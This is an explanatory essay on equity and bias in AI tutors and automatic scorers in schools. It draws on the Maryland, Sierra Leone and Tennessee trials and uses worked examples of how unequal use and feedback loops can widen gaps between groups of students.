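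Suppose the scorer takes one of the two points off a fifth of the correct answers written in clumsy English. A student who writes that way and understands everything will average 1.8 points, or 90%. Over 40 answers, the chance variation in her scores will mostly even out, but the loss of ten percentage points will remain and could lower her grade by a full letter.

Practice scores are hard to compare because an adaptive program gives students different questions. One student might get 15 of 20 questions right on reading a distance–time graph, while another gets the same score on problems with two forces. Both would get 75% on the report card, although the second student has done harder physics.

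*Perspectives and potential issues in using artificial intelligence for computer science education* (Vepsäläinen and Juntunen, 2025) cites a survey in which students generally supported AI for teaching and administration. They were uneasy about its use in admissions, examinations and placements because they doubted its accuracy.

The same test score can be used for several purposes. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, the site of one of the 2026 trials, middle-school students take a test called MAP three times a year. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that the district uses the mathematics score to choose students for remedial sessions. In the trial, Khan Academy also imported the score to set each student's practice exercises, though teachers could adjust the level. A student who scored low because she misread the questions could therefore be placed in a remedial session and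 given easier work there. MAP scores were also used to measure the trial's results. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from the state's annual test, which plays no part in choosing the exercises.

### How teachers read the output

Danks and London illustrate interpretation bias, the misreading of a tool's output, with a monitoring system that assigns each person a "surveillance value". The number could mean the chance that the person is doing something suspicious, the system's uncertainty about who the person is, or the person's similarity to past offenders.

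A physics department could misread a risk score of 0.7 in the same way. Suppose the score means that a student is at greater risk than 70% of her class, and 10 students in a class of 100 usually fail. If the ranking were perfect, she would have about the 30th-highest risk and would pass. A teacher who read 0.7 as a 70% chance of failing might move her to an easier course.

Vepsäläinen and Juntunen's review defines automation bias as putting too much trust in a machine's suggestions. The available evidence suggests that how often people override a tool depends on what leads them to check it. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi had expert tutors supervise an AI tutor for 165 students in five British secondary schools. The tutors could rewrite any message before the student saw it, but they approved about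 three-quarters with almost no changes. They may have deferred to the machine, but the students learned at least as much as those with human tutors alone, so most of the drafts were probably good.

These tutors' main task was checking, and they saw one message at a time, unlike a science teacher with 120 automatic scores to review on a Sunday evening.

People also tend to leave a tool's settings alone. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave half of 30 University of Maryland instructors an AI study assistant for their courses. It answered questions directly unless the instructor switched it to a mode that guides students towards the answer. Only two instructors ended the term in that mode. An equity problem caused by the default would have reached nearly every class that used the assistant.

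Teachers do not always follow advice about which students should use a tool. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) describes an Arizona district that gave 6,000 middle-school students an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. The district encouraged teachers to use it with struggling students, but some assigned it to whole classes and others did not use it.

This evidence concerns tutoring messages, settings and assignments. Little research has measured how often science teachers correct a wrong automatic score, or whether they correct it equally often for English learners. The rescoring requests in Texas aren't enough to tell, because schools chose which answers to challenge.

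### The Maryland trial

Liu and colleagues compared instructors who taught the same or similar courses to 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. The subjects ranged from STEM to the humanities. The assistant was built on GPT-4o and used materials that each instructor had selected.

Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90. Across all courses, the estimated drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support (P < 0.10). The estimated drop for first-generation students, the first in their families to attend college, was more than twice that for other students. Liu and colleagues found only limited evidence of other differences between groups.

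The first-generation result appeared in both the same-course comparison and the full sample. But the full sample includes the same-course sections, so the two findings are not independent.

The larger difficulty is that hardly anyone used the assistant. Only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session, as Bartanen notes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026). If the whole loss had come from using it, the average loss per user would have been

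0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

On a bell curve, a loss that large would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Asking a chatbot a few questions can't plausibly do that. Bartanen, an education professor, thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the negative findings for this reason.

The losses could still be real if access changed something other than use of the assistant. Liu and colleagues point to the wider AI environment at the university. An official assistant might, for example, have encouraged students to use other chatbots. The instructors may also have differed between groups. With only 15 in each group, a few who graded strictly or set fewer quizzes could lower the averages for everyone they taught. If strict grading hurts first-generation students more, it would produce their larger loss even if AI had no effect.

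In an older trial with better results, *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues used a chatbot without generative AI to message students in large undergraduate courses. Final grades rose, students made more use of support such as tutoring, and the effects were generally similar across groups. One plausible reason is that the chatbot contacted students first. The University of Maryland is holding off on offering its assistant more widely, according to Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*.

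### The Sierra Leone and Tennessee trials

In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI report a trial with 1,763 students in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes were meant to use the AI model Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. Teachers planned these lessons, and students worked in pairs, one typing while the other took notes. After nine weeks, the Gemini classes were 0.258 standard deviations ahead, roughly the difference between the 50th and 60th percentiles. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.

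Students who started with stronger mathematics gained more. The published estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above the average and about 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below it.

In the Tennessee trial, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose which grades in 18 middle schools would use Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, in their remedial mathematics sessions. Over two years the program raised scores by 0.04 standard deviations per term and by about 0.06 to 0.08 over a school year. These gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI. Although the software was free and the sessions were compulsory, students rarely used the tutor. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

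The table shows how much larger or smaller the effect was for particular groups. The ranges for Tennessee and most of those for Sierra Leone were approximated from the published standard errors.

| Group | Difference in effect | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| **Sierra Leone (average effect 0.258)** | | |
| One standard deviation stronger in mathematics | +0.195 | 0.07 to 0.32 |
| One standard deviation stronger in reading | −0.027 | −0.15 to 0.09 |
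| Girls, compared with boys | +0.083 | −0.10 to 0.27 |
| Grade 8, compared with grade 7 | +0.429 | 0.15 to 0.71 |
| **Tennessee (average effect 0.040 per term)** | | |
| One standard deviation stronger in mathematics | +0.013 | −0.07 to 0.09 |
| Girls, compared with boys | +0.021 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| Black students, compared with others | −0.008 | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Free or reduced-price meals, compared with others | +0.005 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
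| Special education, compared with others | +0.002 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The Tennessee differences are all close to zero, but their ranges are wide compared with the small average effect. Poorer students might have gained almost nothing, or roughly twice as much as their classmates. Oreopoulos and Low therefore claim only that there were no large differences. Because students used the AI tutor so little, the results are even weaker evidence about whether the tutor itself treats groups equally.

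In Sierra Leone, grade 7 did slightly worse with Gemini (−0.078), while grade 8 gained about 0.35. Both grades took the same test, so eighth-graders probably started with higher scores, and some of the apparent advantage of stronger students may be a difference between grades. The comparison between grades is also fragile because only 16 of the classes were in grade 7.

The result for reading is surprising, since a tutor that teaches in writing should favour good readers. Working in pairs may have helped weak readers, or nearly all the students may have read too poorly for the differences to matter. The researchers still suspect literacy is a barrier. They couldn't connect conversations to individual students' results because students shared devices.

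### Whose bias is an unequal gain?

Whether an unequal gain counts as bias depends on the kind of equality expected. If students should gain equally, the Sierra Leone lessons were biased against those who started behind. By the weaker standard that nobody should end up worse off, the lessons probably were not biased against most of those students, although the grade 7 result is a warning. Schools that bought the tutor to close gaps, an aim the LearnLM team shares, should care about equal gains, while schools that mainly wanted to raise the average might accept the result.

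Strong students learn faster from almost any lesson, but in the trial their advantage was larger in Gemini classes than in the comparison group's ordinary classes. A student who started one standard deviation ahead of another finished about 0.38 ahead in Gemini classes, compared with about 0.19 in ordinary ones. Something about the Gemini lessons seems to have increased the advantage, unless the difference between grades explains it.

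The trial doesn't show whether the tutor or the lesson around it caused this result. Gemini may have explained too little to students who lacked the basics. The stronger partner in each pair may also have done most of the thinking, or the teachers' opening prompts may have suited the strongest students. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same tutor to some students alone and to others in pairs, or by running the same lesson with two different tutors.

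The assistant's replies can't have harmed the Maryland students who never saw them. If first-generation students really lost more, most of that loss came from the rollout, the courses or the instructors. Calling it a bias of the assistant would lead the university to fix the assistant instead of those causes.

### Who gets the benefit

Unequal use can produce unequal gains even when a tool works equally well for everyone who uses it. If students gain 0.3 standard deviations by using a tutor regularly, and 40% of one group but 10% of another use it regularly, the groups' average gains are 0.12 and 0.03.

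As a rule of thumb, only about 5% of students use an educational program as much as its makers recommend, which researchers call the five-percent problem. Oreopoulos and Low cite research in which advantaged families were more likely to take up optional resources.

Disadvantaged students don't always use AI tools less. In Maryland, Hispanic students were more likely than white students to use the assistant, and students with the lowest high-school grades generally used it more than those with higher ones. Goblins reached some English learners and students with disabilities, according to Barshay, perhaps because it could speak Spanish and six other languages. The half of students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. More motivated students may have used it more, so this comparison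 can't show that Goblins caused the higher scores.

Schools' own rules can also lead to unequal use. In Hamilton County, schools typically gave priority to remedial reading for students who scored low in both reading and mathematics, so these students were less likely to get the mathematics tutor.

Making a tutor easier to open may not lead students to use it more. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default, and Oreopoulos and Low saw no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) cites classroom studies in which more than 80% of students tried a tutor, but some pasted questions in and copied the answers out. In those studies, how students used the tutor predicted their results better than how much they used it.

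### Feedback loops

A feedback loop arises when a tool's output changes the data that the tool or its makers receive next. One such loop runs through the training set. Suppose 15% of the students using the bell-jar program are English learners. Fluent students submit 20 answers a term, but English learners, discouraged by low scores, submit only 5. The English learners' share of the new answers is

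(0.15 × 5) / (0.15 × 5 + 0.85 × 20) = 4.2%

If the makers retrain the scorer on these answers, it may get worse at reading learner English, and more English learners may give up.

In the second year of the Tennessee trial, a student at the 90th percentile recorded 387 exercise sessions and a student at the 10th percentile recorded 13. A model trained on those logs would have about 30 times as many sessions from the first student as from the second. Only 14.5% of the messages to Khanmigo contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, so the logs also contain little evidence of how students think. It is reasonable to argue that a tutor retrained on such records would serve light users worse, but nobody in the three trials retrained one and tested this.

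A second loop starts with a low score, which leads to easier work and so to fewer chances to show more. Say that the bell-jar program unlocks harder questions after two full marks in a row, and that two students both understand sound. The scorer gives full marks to 90% of the fluent student's correct answers and 60% of the English learner's:

| Chance of still being on the easier questions | Fluent student | English learner |
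|---|---|---|
| After one attempt | 19% | 64% |
| After three attempts | 0.7% | 26% |

If the program allows only one attempt, most English learners who understand the topic stay on the easier questions. Allowing more attempts reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

In Tennessee, some students got out of a similar loop. Among first-year students who continued into autumn 2025, 46% scored above the threshold for remedial mathematics and left the sessions. Some had improved, while others had probably scored unusually low the first time. They got out because the district retested them with questions that did not depend on their practice exercises. These results don't show what happens in a program that relies only on its own scores.

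These departures also bias the data from a tool's current users. Students leave remedial sessions when they do well, so those who remain are increasingly the ones the program helped least. Students with and without Khanmigo had similar starting scores across the whole sample, but among those still in the sessions, the Khanmigo students had started 0.088 standard deviations lower than the others. A company that judged its tutor by current users would underestimate it, and would collect its next data from students who tend to learn more slowly.

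A feedback loop can also involve the teacher. Students who used the Maryland assistant were more likely than non-users in the same courses to say they asked their instructor fewer questions. Instructors could adjust their teaching to what students typed into the assistant, but those questions came from only about 15% of the class. An instructor who relied on them might plan the next lecture around the wrong difficulties. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the students who used the assistant may already have been less inclined to ask their instructor questions.

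Schools could measure the low-score loop with little extra work by giving a few low-scoring students harder questions. The bell-jar program, for example, could give one in twenty of them, chosen at random, the harder question about sound in solids, and a teacher could mark the answers. If 200 students score low and six of the ten who get the question answer it well, the program is holding back far more students than it should.
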